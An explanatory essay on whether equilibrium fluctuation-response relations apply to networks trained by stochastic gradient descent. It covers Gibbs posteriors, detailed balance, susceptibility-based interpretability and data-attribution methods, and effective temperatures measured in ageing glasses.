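# Do equilibrium fluctuation-response relations hold for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent?

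## What is a fluctuation-response relation, and what does it assume?

A fluctuation-response relation is an equation that expresses a system's response to a small push in terms of how the system fluctuates when it is not pushed. The first example comes from Einstein's work on Brownian motion, which relates how fast suspended particles spread out to how fast they drift under a weak force. *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008), a review of the subject, traces the idea from there through Johnson's measurements of voltage noise in resistors and Onsager's papers of 1931 to Kubo's general theory. Many physicists call the result the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. Sokolov (2026), in *Formal Fluctuation-Response Relations for Non-Stationary Systems*, prefers the broader name "fluctuation-response relation" because people now apply the relation in fields where dissipation is not defined.

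Some methods for interpreting neural networks likewise measure how quantities vary together across many settings of a network's weights, and infer from this how the network would respond to a change in its training data. The relation behind this inference is exact for a family of probability distributions called Gibbs distributions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, need not produce a Gibbs distribution, so the inference may not be sound for networks trained with it.

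The relation holds by calculus for the Bayesian posterior, a distribution that favours weights with low loss. We cannot use calculus to determine whether the sampling algorithm actually reaches the posterior, or whether real training responds to a change in the data as the posterior does.

### Training as a random process

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, written $w$ here. The loss $L(w)$ measures how badly the network does on its training data, averaged over the examples. Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Computing the gradient of the loss on all the data at every step would be slow, so SGD picks a random handful of examples, a minibatch $B$, and moves the weights a little way downhill on the loss for those examples alone:

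$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L_B(w_k).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Gradient noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the gradient on all the data. It averages to zero, but it leads two runs from the same starting point to different weights. The final weights of many runs therefore follow a probability distribution. "Fluctuation" means the spread of this distribution, and "response" means the change in its averages when the data change.

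For small learning rates a continuous equation approximates the process. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as

$$dw = -\nabla L(w)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta/S}\;C(w)^{1/2}\,dW,$$

where $S$ is the number of examples in a minibatch, $C(w)$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and $dW$ is the increment of a Brownian motion. Physicists know this form well. A particle in a warm fluid obeys a Langevin equation, which also combines a downhill force with random kicks. In the simplest Langevin equation the kicks have the same strength everywhere and in every direction. In SGD their strength depends on the data and on the current weights.

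### The static identity

The static relation concerns the final shift of an average under a lasting push. Let a knob $h$, such as the extra weight on one kind of training example, change the distribution smoothly, so that each value of $h$ has its own density $p_h(w)$. Let $\varphi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, for instance the loss on a test question. Then

$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle\varphi\rangle_h=\int\varphi\,\frac{\partial p_h}{\partial h}\,dw=\int\varphi\,\frac{\partial \ln p_h}{\partial h}\,p_h\,dw=\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\varphi,\frac{\partial \ln p_h}{\partial h}\right).$$

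The second step multiplies and divides by $p_h$. The third uses the fact that total probability stays at one, so $\partial\ln p_h/\partial h$ has mean zero and the average of its product with $\varphi$ is a covariance. The derivation requires that the density be differentiable in $h$ and that the derivative can be moved inside the integral. It assumes no physics and nothing about how the weights came to have this distribution.

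The identity is hard to use in practice because one must know how $\ln p_h$ depends on $h$, and Sokolov calls such relations "formal" for this reason. Away from equilibrium the density is generally hard to obtain, as *Generalized second fluctuation-dissipation theorem in the nonequilibrium steady state* (2021) points out, because it solves a differential equation in as many dimensions as the system has variables, which for a network may be billions.

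A Gibbs distribution removes this obstacle. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-L_h(w)/T)$, possibly times a fixed prior, with a temperature $T$ that sets how far the weights stray from the lowest loss. Taking the logarithm leaves $-L_h/T$, the prior, which does not depend on $h$, and a normalising constant, which does not depend on $w$ and so drops out of any covariance. Write $\Delta L$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$. The identity becomes

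$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle\varphi\rangle_h=-\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi,\Delta L).$$

The right-hand side can be computed from samples of the unperturbed distribution. If $\varphi$ tends to be high at weights where the change in the data raises the loss, the change lowers the average of $\varphi$, because the distribution moves away from those weights.

Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove this form for neural networks in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*. They replace $1/T$ with the number of examples times an inverse temperature, and they call the derivative divided by that product a susceptibility. The same result appears in statistics, where *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) gives the sensitivity of a posterior average to a modelling choice as a posterior covariance, under mild regularity conditions.

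The identity holds for the Gibbs distribution even when a simulation fails to sample from it, as happened in Elliott and Murfet's simulation of the Ising model of a magnet. The model is a grid of spins that point up or down and have lower energy when neighbours agree. A wall with a single gap divided their 20-by-20 grid into halves. At each temperature they drew 20,000 configurations and computed the covariance of one spin on the left with the total spin of each half. By the identity, this covariance gives each half's response to a small magnetic field on that one spin. At its peak, at intermediate temperatures, the left half's covariance was more than 25 times the right half's. Below the temperature at which the spins align, both computed covariances collapsed. They are large there under the true Gibbs distribution, but the simulation had become stuck in one of the two aligned states, so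 its samples no longer came from that distribution.

### A particle on a spring

The smallest complete example is a particle at position $x$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, in a fluid so thick that inertia does not matter (the overdamped case). Its energy is $kx^2/2$, which plays the part of the loss. A force $f$ acts on it as well:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\mu(-kx+f)+\text{noise}.$$

The mobility $\mu$ is the drift speed per unit of force. The noise has a strength $D$, the diffusion constant, such that a free particle would spread with variance $2Dt$. With no force the particle settles into a Gaussian distribution with variance $D/(\mu k)$. In a fluid at temperature $T$ the two constants obey the Einstein relation,

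$$D=\mu T,$$

with temperature in units of energy. The variance is then $T/k$.

A unit force moves the particle's mean position by $1/k$, to the point where the spring balances the force. Dividing the unpushed particle's variance by the temperature gives the same distance, $(T/k)/T=1/k$, as the fluctuation-response relation predicts. A stiffer spring reduces both the particle's fluctuations and its response to the force.

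The equality between the response and the variance divided by temperature depends on the Einstein relation, $D = \mu T$. If the noise doubles while the mobility stays fixed, the variance doubles, but the mean still moves by $1/k$ because the balance of spring and force does not involve the noise. The variance divided by the fluid's temperature is then twice the response. With one spring, replacing $T$ with $D/\mu$ restores the equality. Physicists call such a fitted value an effective temperature.

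Changing a network's data resembles changing the spring's stiffness $k$ more than applying a uniform force. Sokolov works through the case of changing $k$, which experimenters can produce by varying the intensity of a laser that traps a small particle. The mean of $x^2$ changes with $k$ at a rate $-T/k^2$, and the covariance of $x^2$ with the change in energy reproduces this exactly. The mean position stays at zero by symmetry, so a response of zero may reflect the choice of observable rather than the absence of any effect.

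### The dynamic relation

The dynamic relation concerns the response at each time after the push. It uses two functions. Let the push change the loss by $-hA(w)$, where $A$ is some function of the weights; for the spring, $A$ is the position and $h$ the force. The correlation function $C(t)$ is the covariance, in the unpushed system, between $\varphi$ at one moment and $A$ a time $t$ earlier. The response function $R(t)$ is the change in the average of $\varphi$ a time $t$ after a very brief push of unit total strength. For weak pushes the effects add, so $R$ determines the response to a push of any shape. The relation is

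$$R(t)=-\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{dC(t)}{dt}\qquad\text{for } t>0,$$

and $R(t)$ is zero for negative times, since no response comes before its cause.

Sokolov derives the relation by applying a small constant push $h$ until the system settles, then removing it at time zero. At that moment the weights still have the pushed density, which is the unpushed density multiplied by $1+h(A-\langle A\rangle)/T$. They then move under the unpushed dynamics, so the average of $\varphi$ is still displaced by $hC(t)/T$ at time $t$. This displacement is also the sum of the remaining effects of all the earlier pushing, $h\int_t^\infty R(s)\,ds$. Setting the two expressions equal and differentiating gives the relation. The derivation requires a memoryless (Markov) process, in which the probabilities of future states depend only on the present state, and a settled distribution that is Gibbs both with and without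 the push.

For the spring, $C(t)=(T/k)e^{-\mu kt}$ and $R(t)=\mu e^{-\mu kt}$, which satisfy the relation at every $t$. Because correlations eventually die away, integrating $R$ over all times gives $C(0)/T$, which is the static relation. The dynamic version is stronger, since two whole curves must agree. It also applies when someone changes the data and measures the network before it has settled.

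Seifert and Speck (2009), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem in Nonequilibrium Steady States*, derive a counterpart of the equilibrium relation for any steady state. It replaces energy divided by temperature with $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the steady-state density. Like the static identity, it requires knowing $p$.

### Steady states, currents and detailed balance

In a steady state the distribution no longer changes, although each particle, or each set of weights, keeps moving. That can happen in two quite different ways, and the probability current tells them apart. For a particle in one dimension under a force $F$, *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (2012) gives the current as

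$$j(x)=\mu F(x)\,p(x)-D\,\frac{dp}{dx}.$$

The first term is the flow driven by the force, and the second is diffusion from regions of high density to regions of low density. For the particle on the spring, the two cancel everywhere. If the particle is instead on a ring, with a constant force driving it round, the density again settles to a fixed shape, but the particle keeps circulating, so the current never stops.

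Detailed balance rules out such circulation by requiring every transition in the steady state to be as frequent as its reverse. The probability of being at $a$ and then at $b$ a time $t$ later must equal the probability of being at $b$ and then at $a$, so the process is statistically the same when run backwards. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) equates equilibrium with stationarity plus time reversibility. A nonzero circulating current shows that detailed balance is broken, but the absence of a net current does not always show that it holds. In an example from *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), a velocity fluctuates around a nonzero mean. Its total current is zero, but detailed balance fails because reversing time also reverses velocities. This matters for training methods with momentum, which, unlike plain SGD, give the weights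 a velocity.

Entropy production measures how far a process is from looking the same in both directions of time. Over a stretch of steady running it is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a path and the probability of the same path in reverse. For the one-dimensional particle its rate is

$$\int \frac{j(x)^2}{D\,p(x)}\,dx,$$

which is zero in equilibrium and positive otherwise. On a ring with no other forces than the driving force $f$ it comes to $\mu f^2/T$, the power that the force supplies divided by the temperature.

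Detailed balance and the Gibbs form often go together, but neither guarantees the other. *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2015) shows how to build sampling algorithms with a chosen steady-state density. *Understanding MCMC Dynamics as Flows on the Wasserstein Space* (2019) restates the recipe as choosing any valid diffusion matrix and then adding a term from any skew-symmetric matrix. The added term makes probability circulate without changing the density, so a Gibbs distribution can coexist with permanent currents.

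Whether the relation holds with these currents depends on how the push is applied. Take a particle in a plane with energy $(x^2+y^2)/2$ and mobility one, and add to its downhill drift an equally strong anticlockwise drift around the origin. The added drift leaves the Gaussian density unchanged. If the push shifts the energy function and the circulation together, the mean moves as the covariance predicts. If the push is instead a unit force along $x$, the covariance predicts a shift of one unit along $x$, but the mean moves half a unit along $x$ and half a unit along $y$. The density before the push is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to tell them apart.

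### The assumptions, one at a time

The equilibrium relation for a dynamical system rests on four separate assumptions, and training can violate any of them without violating the rest.

The relation assumes that training has reached a steady state. It has not if training stops while the average weights are still moving, or if the learning rate is lowered during training. Sokolov also derives a relation for this case, but the variable in the covariance then depends on the state at two times, and computing it requires the probabilities of passing from one state to another, with and without the push.

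The steady state must also have the Gibbs form, with the loss itself in the exponent. Sokolov gives an example that lacks this form, a diffusing particle that jumps back to the origin at random moments, at a rate $\lambda$. Its density falls off exponentially with distance from the origin, and its mean distance is $\sqrt{D/\lambda}$, where $D$ is the diffusion coefficient. The general static identity gives the correct response to a change in $\lambda$, but the density has to be calculated first because there is no energy function to read it from. For SGD, *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) states as a proposition that the dynamics in general break detailed balance and that any steady state departs from the Gibbs distribution. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) finds an exception, a limit in which SGD on a linear network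 satisfies detailed balance exactly.

A fluctuation-response relation assumes that noise strength is proportional to mobility, with the same temperature in every direction. This holds in a fluid because the same molecular collisions both jostle a particle and slow it down. SGD has no comparable mechanism linking its gradient noise to how the weights respond to a gradient. For example, suppose two particles are on separate springs, each with stiffness 1 and mobility 1, but with noise strengths of 1 and 4. Their positions have variances of 1 and 4, while a unit force moves either particle by 1. Detailed balance holds and no current flows, but no single temperature converts both variances into the correct responses. Huang and Deng note that SGD would settle into a Gibbs distribution if its noise were isotropic and independent of the weights, and that real gradient noise is neither. Theorists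 who need the Gibbs form for a proof often study Langevin dynamics instead, as *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) explicitly does.

Finally, the push must be small, though how small depends on the case. A force on the spring causes a shift exactly proportional to the force, whatever its size. For a change in stiffness, the linear formula is only approximate. Raising $k$ by a tenth multiplies the variance by 0.909, close to the formula's 0.900, but doubling $k$ halves the variance, while the formula predicts zero. Near a phase transition the derivative can diverge, and the linear formula then fails for even the smallest push.

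*Fluctuation-Dissipation* recounts a deeper objection from the physicist van Kampen. In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast, so a linear approximation to any one trajectory soon fails. By this reasoning, the theory could describe electrons in a conductor for one second only if the electric field were below $10^{-20}$ volts per metre, which contradicts experience. The accepted reply is that the relation concerns averages over many trajectories, which respond far more smoothly than any single one. A predicted response for a network should therefore be tested against the average over many training runs, because a single retrained network may differ greatly from the prediction even when the relation holds.

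## How do interpretability methods use posterior covariances?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. They often use ablation, switching off one part to see which predictions get worse. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrow an experiment from the physics of materials instead. They ask how each part of the network would respond if the training data changed slightly. Retraining the network for every change would take a lot of compute, so they calculate the response as a covariance, using the static relation for a Gibbs distribution.

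### From a change in the data to a covariance

Their networks are language models, which take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to each possible next token. The loss on a token $y$ after a context $x$ is $\ell_{xy}(w)=-\log p(y\mid x,w)$, which is small when the network gives that token a high probability.

Let $q$ be the distribution of the training text and $q'$ a probe distribution, such as computer code or legal opinions. Mixing in a small share $h$ of the probe text gives

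$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q'.$$

The average loss becomes $L^h=(1-h)L+hL'$, where $L'$ is the average loss on the probe text. The derivative of $L^h$ with respect to $h$ is $\Delta L=L'-L$, which is how much worse a network with weights $w$ does on the probe text than on the training text.

The weights follow a Gibbs posterior with density proportional to $\exp(-n\beta L^h(w))\,\pi(w)$, where $\pi$ is the prior and the number of examples $n$ times an inverse temperature $\beta$ again stands in for $1/T$. The static identity then gives the susceptibility of an observable $\varphi$:

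$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\varphi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi,\Delta L).$$

The choice of observable decides which part of the network the susceptibility describes. Baker and colleagues study attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the standard design for language models) that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They split the weights into $w=(u,v)$, with $v$ inside the head and $u$ everywhere else, and write $w^*=(u^*,v^*)$ for the trained network. Their observable is

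$$\varphi_C(w)=\delta(u-u^*)\,[L(w)-L(w^*)].$$

The delta function freezes all weights outside the head, which leaves the excess loss from varying the head alone.

### Sampling near one network

The full posterior covers every network that could have fitted the data. Sampling from it is infeasible for a large model, and the researchers want to know about one particular network anyway. They therefore replace the prior with a quadratic penalty on distance from the trained weights, which gives the local posterior

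$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the actual dataset, and $\gamma$ sets how tightly the penalty holds the weights.

To draw samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeats the step

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\Big]+\xi_t .$$

This is a minibatch gradient step with an added term that pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ and Gaussian noise $\xi_t$ of variance $\epsilon$. If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the visited weights approximately follow the local posterior.

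For each head they run one set of chains that varies only that head's weights, and they use another set that varies all the weights. Writing $K$ for the excess loss $L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)$, the estimate is

$$\hat\chi=-\langle K\,\Delta L\rangle_{\text{head}}+\langle K\rangle_{\text{head}}\,\langle \Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}} .$$

Two kinds of chain are needed because the delta function restricts only the averages that contain $\varphi_C$. The result equals minus the covariance of $K$ and $\Delta L$ in the head-only samples, plus $\langle K\rangle_{\text{head}}$ times the gap between the two averages of $\Delta L$, so it differs from an ordinary covariance.

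The same calculation works for a single token. Replacing $\Delta L$ with $\ell_{xy}-L$ gives the per-token susceptibility,

$$\chi_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L),$$

and averaging it over the tokens of the probe text recovers $\chi$. Baker and colleagues checked this by estimating both quantities for every head and dataset. The correlation was 0.958, and the slope of the fitted line was 9.79, where their scaling implied 10. The check shows that the two estimates are consistent with each other, but both come from posterior samples, so it does not show that either predicts a real response.

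They interpret the sign after subtracting each head's mean. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, as expected if the head helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against predicting the token. The same token can have either sign. In text from scientific papers, one head had positive values for "to" as an ordinary English word and negative values for "to" inside typesetting commands.

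### The induction circuit in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several sources and built a response matrix with one row per token and one column per head. For each layer, they then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows vary most.

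The first component accounts for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second, and it moves all the heads together. It broadly separates word endings from word starts and spaces, and Baker and colleagues connect it with learning to divide text into words. The heads may move together partly because of the estimator, since $\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}}$ is the same number for every head and enters all their values with the same sign.

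The second component distinguishes the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repeated sequences. For example, when a rare name starts to reappear in a document, the circuit helps the network complete it. The five heads in this network that earlier work had identified as part of the circuit all had positive loadings on the second component, and the other eleven had negative loadings. The circuit's heads were distinguished in the same way in three more networks trained from different random seeds. A third component matched known bracket-matching heads, but less cleanly.

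The agreement across four networks is good evidence that posterior fluctuations carry information about how a network is organised. But the second component holds only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other, and the researchers knew which heads to look for. A separate analysis, which used whole datasets instead of tokens and followed the network through training, also separated the induction heads from the rest of the second layer.

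Baker and colleagues did not retrain the network on altered data and compare the outcome with $\chi$, so their results don't test whether the covariances predict how the network responds to a change in the data. Sorting heads by their covariances could succeed even if those predictions were wrong.

### Influence between examples

Another way to change the data is to make some examples count more than others. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies networks trained on simulated physical systems, including one of 64 colliding grains, and uses a numerical feature $\psi(x)$ of each example. If examples with high $\psi$ count slightly more, the derivative of the loss with respect to the size of this change is the covariance of $\psi$ and the loss across the data. The susceptibility is then a covariance over network weights, and one of the two quantities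 in it is this covariance over the data.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, change the weight of a single training example, to find out which examples are responsible for a given behaviour. Their observable is the loss on a query example $j$. Giving training example $i$ a weight $\rho_i$ makes the posterior density proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i\rho_i\ell_i(w))\,\pi(w)$, and differentiating at $\rho_i=1$ gives the Bayesian influence function:

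$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j)=\frac{\partial\langle\ell_j\rangle}{\partial\rho_i}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j).$$

If the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ rise and fall together across the posterior, giving more weight to $i$ lowers the expected loss on $j$. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three".

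Statisticians have used a simpler version of this quantity since the 1970s. The classical influence function assumes that training finds an exact minimum $w^*$ of the total loss, and asks how that minimum moves. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss at $w^*$. Adding a small amount $\delta$ to the weight of example $i$ adds $\delta\nabla\ell_i$ to the gradient, so the minimum moves by $-\delta H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. The loss on the query changes at the rate

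$$\mathrm{IF}(i,j)=-\nabla\ell_j^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i .$$

This formula requires an invertible Hessian, so the loss must curve in every direction away from the minimum. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, because many changes to their weights don't change the loss.

When the Hessian is invertible and the dataset is large, the two influence functions agree. The posterior is then close to a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Over the small region this Gaussian covers, each example's loss is nearly linear in the weights, so the covariance of two examples' losses is approximately $\nabla\ell_j^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. The next correction is $-\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H_jH^{-1}H_iH^{-1})$, where $H_i$ and $H_j$ are the Hessians of the two losses. It has one more factor of $H^{-1}$ than the main term, and $H$ grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the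 correction becomes negligible by comparison.

For the local posterior, the penalty replaces $H$ with $H+\gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Practitioners already add such a term, called damping, to the classical formula so that the inverse exists. Suppose there is one weight, the total loss is $kw^2/2$, and the losses on the training example and the query have slopes $a$ and $b$. The shift in the minimum changes the query loss at the rate $-ab/k$, while the local covariance gives $-ab/(k+\gamma)$. With $\gamma=1$, the two differ by about 1% when $k=100$, but by a factor of 101 when $k=0.01$. In a flat direction, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the penalty.

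### Patterning: solving for the data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from a desired change in the network's internal structure and solve for the change in the data that should produce it.

Let $\mu$ be a list of posterior averages, for example one for each attention head. Let $X$ be the matrix of susceptibilities, with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. If $dh$ lists the changes in the examples' weights, then, leaving out the constant factor $n\beta$,

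$$d\mu=X\,dh .$$

There are usually many more examples than observables, so many choices of $dh$ give the same $d\mu$. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse $X^\dagger$ gives the smallest one, $dh=X^\dagger d\mu$. If no reweighting can produce the desired change, it gives the smallest of those that come closest.

The singular value decomposition, $X=\sum_\alpha\sigma_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}$, makes the solution easier to interpret. Each $v_\alpha$ is a pattern across the data, each $u_\alpha$ is a pattern across the observables, and $\sigma_\alpha$ is the strength of the link between them. In these terms, $dh$ is a sum of the data patterns $v_\alpha$ whose $\sigma_\alpha$ is not zero. The coefficient of each pattern is

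$$c_\alpha=\frac{u_\alpha\cdot d\mu}{\sigma_\alpha},$$

the part of the target that lies along $u_\alpha$, divided by the strength of the link.

If the target is a single $u_\alpha$, the solution is proportional to the matching $v_\alpha$. For example, to strengthen the induction circuit, one gives more weight to the tokens paired with it in the second component.

Dividing by small singular values magnifies errors. Elliott and Murfet note that an error of size $\delta$ in estimating $\sigma$ produces an error of about $\delta/\sigma^2$ in its inverse. If the true value is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.08, the inverse changes from 10 to 12.5. The same error on a singular value of 10 changes the inverse by only 0.0002. They recommend replacing $1/\sigma$ with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+r)$, where $r$ is a small positive number. This expression stays bounded as $\sigma$ approaches zero, but it introduces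 a bias that grows with $r$.

Wang and Murfet also use the equation to choose between two algorithms that fit the training data equally well. The task is to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. A network can check the nesting, or it can check only that there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones. Wang and Murfet chose training data on which both methods give the right answer.

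Bayesian theory uses the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ to predict which solution the posterior prefers. The coefficient is lower when the weights near a solution can vary more freely with little increase in loss. For solutions $A$ and $B$ with equal loss, the leading term in the log posterior odds for $A$ over $B$ is $(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)\log n$. Data that favour nesting over counting should therefore lower the coefficient for nesting and raise the one for counting. The matrix $X$ now has two rows, one for each solution. If the rows are orthogonal and have equal norm, the pseudo-inverse changes each example's weight in proportion to its susceptibility for counting minus its susceptibility for nesting.

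In both applications, the susceptibilities come from networks that have finished training, but the new weights apply from the start of another training run. Wang and Murfet report that retraining mostly shifted the networks in the intended direction.

### What is exact and what is approximate

All these methods depend only on the static relation. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies them to networks that predict human preferences, identifies it as the static relation. For the posterior as defined, the covariance exactly equals the derivative. The proof does not require an invertible Hessian, a checkpoint at the minimum, or a model capable of matching the true distribution. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) proves the corresponding identity for a change in temperature. It holds for any observable with a finite average, including in models where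 many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

Elliott and Murfet identify three approximations made in computing a number from this definition. One replaces the loss on the whole data distribution with the loss on a finite dataset. The resulting covariance is exactly the response of the finite-data posterior to reweighting its examples. As an estimate of the response for the whole distribution, it converges when $n\beta$ goes to infinity while $\beta$ goes to zero. Baker and colleagues used $n\beta=30$, so the limit theorem does not give the size of their error.

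Another approximation concerns single heads. The exact formula contains a factor for how much of the full posterior's density lies where all the other weights have their trained values, and the head-only chains do not measure it. This factor is the same for every token, so dividing each head's values by their standard deviation removes it. The division keeps the pattern across tokens but loses the size of one head's response relative to another's.

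The remaining approximation replaces exact posterior averages with averages over SGLD draws.

### Three points of failure

The computed covariance may not describe the trained network, or predict what training would do, if the sampler is inaccurate, the posterior is poorly chosen, or training does not behave like sampling from that posterior.

The SGLD sampler may not reach the local posterior if its steps are too large or its chains too short. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation. Their per-token results used four chains of 100 draws each.

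Even with a perfect sampler, the posterior covariances would depend on $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that no rigorous method exists for choosing them. The transformer experiment used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$. With these values, the penalty outweighs the loss in every direction where the average loss has a curvature below 10. The ordinary Bayesian posterior has $\beta=1$, so $n\beta$ would be a million for a dataset of a million text samples.

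The susceptibility also depends on where the posterior is centred. Elliott and Murfet note that the theory treats $w^*$ as a local minimum, while a real checkpoint is the point where training stopped. Suppose a single weight has average loss $w^2/2$ and the loss on some example is $aw$. If the posterior is centred on the minimum, the excess loss is symmetric and its covariance with the example's loss is zero. If the posterior is instead centred on $w=c$, where training stopped, the settings above give a covariance of about $0.0028\,ac$. The identity is still exact for this off-centre posterior, but the susceptibility now reflects how far the checkpoint is from the minimum.

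When the data change, the posterior response is the shift in an average under the posterior, and the training response is the shift in the outcome of actual training. No theorem shows that the two are equal for SGD. Wang and Murfet assume that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, which they call "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

The two responses can agree even when SGD does not sample from the posterior. In the one-weight example with slopes $a$ and $b$, noiseless gradient descent settles at the minimum, with response $-ab/k$. The posterior without a penalty gives the same value, even though the final weights of gradient descent do not fluctuate. Broken detailed balance in SGD therefore does not by itself invalidate these methods, because they measure fluctuations from a separate sampler. However, an accurate covariance can still mispredict retraining, because the local posterior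 describes only the neighbourhood of one checkpoint, and a new run from a different random start may end far outside it.

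## What was found when the relation was tested in glasses?

The equilibrium relation assumes a steady state, and a glass approaches one so slowly that most experiments end before it gets there. As a liquid cools, its molecules take longer to rearrange. Near the glass transition temperature $T_g$, they rearrange too slowly to keep up with the cooling, and the material hardens before it reaches equilibrium. Its structure then keeps relaxing, more and more slowly, which physicists call ageing. The time since cooling is called the waiting time, $t_w$.

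Ageing is easy to overlook because an average taken at one moment, such as the energy, may hardly change. It appears in quantities that compare two moments, such as the correlation function $C(\tau,t_w)$, which is the covariance between an observable at age $t_w$ and the same observable a time $\tau$ later. This function decays more slowly in an older sample.

*Energy flow, partial equilibration and effective temperatures in systems with slow dynamics* (Cugliandolo, Kurchan and Peliti, 1997) illustrates this with the Ising model. After sudden cooling, neighbouring spins align in patches called domains. Single spins inside a domain flip and flip back quickly, so the correlation soon falls to a plateau. It falls further only as the domain walls move, which takes longer as the domains grow.

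### Plotting response against correlation

Suppose a small constant push begins at age $t_w$. The integrated response $\chi(\tau,t_w)$ is the change in the observable's average a time $\tau$ later, per unit of push. In equilibrium neither function depends on $t_w$, and integrating the dynamic relation gives

$$\chi(\tau)=\frac{C(0)-C(\tau)}{T}.$$

When $\chi$ is plotted against $C$, with one point for each $\tau$, the points lie on a straight line of slope $-1/T$ in equilibrium. For the particle on a spring, the line runs from $C=T/k$, $\chi=0$ just after the push begins to $C=0$, $\chi=1/k$ once the particle has settled.

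In a glass, the points follow this line at first, while the fast motions decorrelate. The slope then becomes shallower, because the slow motions respond less than their fluctuations would imply in equilibrium. Cugliandolo and colleagues write the local slope as $-X/T$ and define the effective temperature as $T_{\rm eff}=T/X$. If the second part of the plot is half as steep as the first, the slow motions have an effective temperature of $2T$. The definition requires only a measured fluctuation and a measured response, so researchers could later apply it to SGD.

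Beyond the bend, some theories of glasses predict a second straight segment, and others predict a continuous curve with a range of effective temperatures. In systems with growing domains, the second segment is flat because correlation continues to fall while the slow motions add almost nothing to the response, which makes the effective temperature infinite. *Violation of the Fluctuation Dissipation Theorem during Domain Growth* (2025) reports this result for an Ising model with long-range interactions for as long as the domains keep growing.

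A single effective temperature for the whole plot can be misleading. Suppose the slope is $-1/T$ over the first half of the correlation's decay and $-1/(3T)$ over the second half. The average slope gives a temperature of $1.5T$, but the fast motions have a temperature of $T$ and the slow ones $3T$. *String Model Predicts Relaxation in Sheared Glass-Forming Liquids* (2026) accordingly treats any effective temperature as dependent on the timescale.

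### Why call it a temperature?

Cugliandolo and colleagues justify the name by imagining a thermometer, a small oscillator of frequency $\omega$ weakly coupled to one observable of the glass. Fluctuations of the observable feed energy into the oscillator. The oscillator also pushes on the glass, and the glass absorbs energy in responding. The oscillator's average energy settles where gain and loss balance, at

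$$T_{\rm eff}(\omega,t_w)=\frac{\omega\,\tilde C(\omega,t_w)}{\chi''(\omega,t_w)},$$

where $\tilde C$ is the strength of the fluctuations at frequency $\omega$, and $\chi''$ is the part of the response that absorbs energy. In equilibrium this ratio equals the temperature of the surroundings, the heat bath, at every frequency.

In an old glass, the fast motions have exchanged energy with the bath many times since the glass was cooled, so a fast oscillator used as a thermometer shows the bath temperature. The slowest motions have not had time to do this, so a slow enough oscillator shows a higher temperature. For a piece of glass that has been in a room for months, Cugliandolo and colleagues expect a thermometer that responds in seconds to show room temperature, and one that responds over weeks to show a higher temperature.

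A temperature should also determine which way heat flows. When coupled to one observable and then another, the oscillator carries energy from the one with the higher effective temperature to the one with the lower. In a solvable model, two separate ageing systems had different effective temperatures for their slow motions, and a weak coupling between the systems made these temperatures nearly equal. The argument requires energy to flow slowly through the system and the observables to interact on the timescale in question. Observables that don't interact on that timescale can have different effective temperatures.

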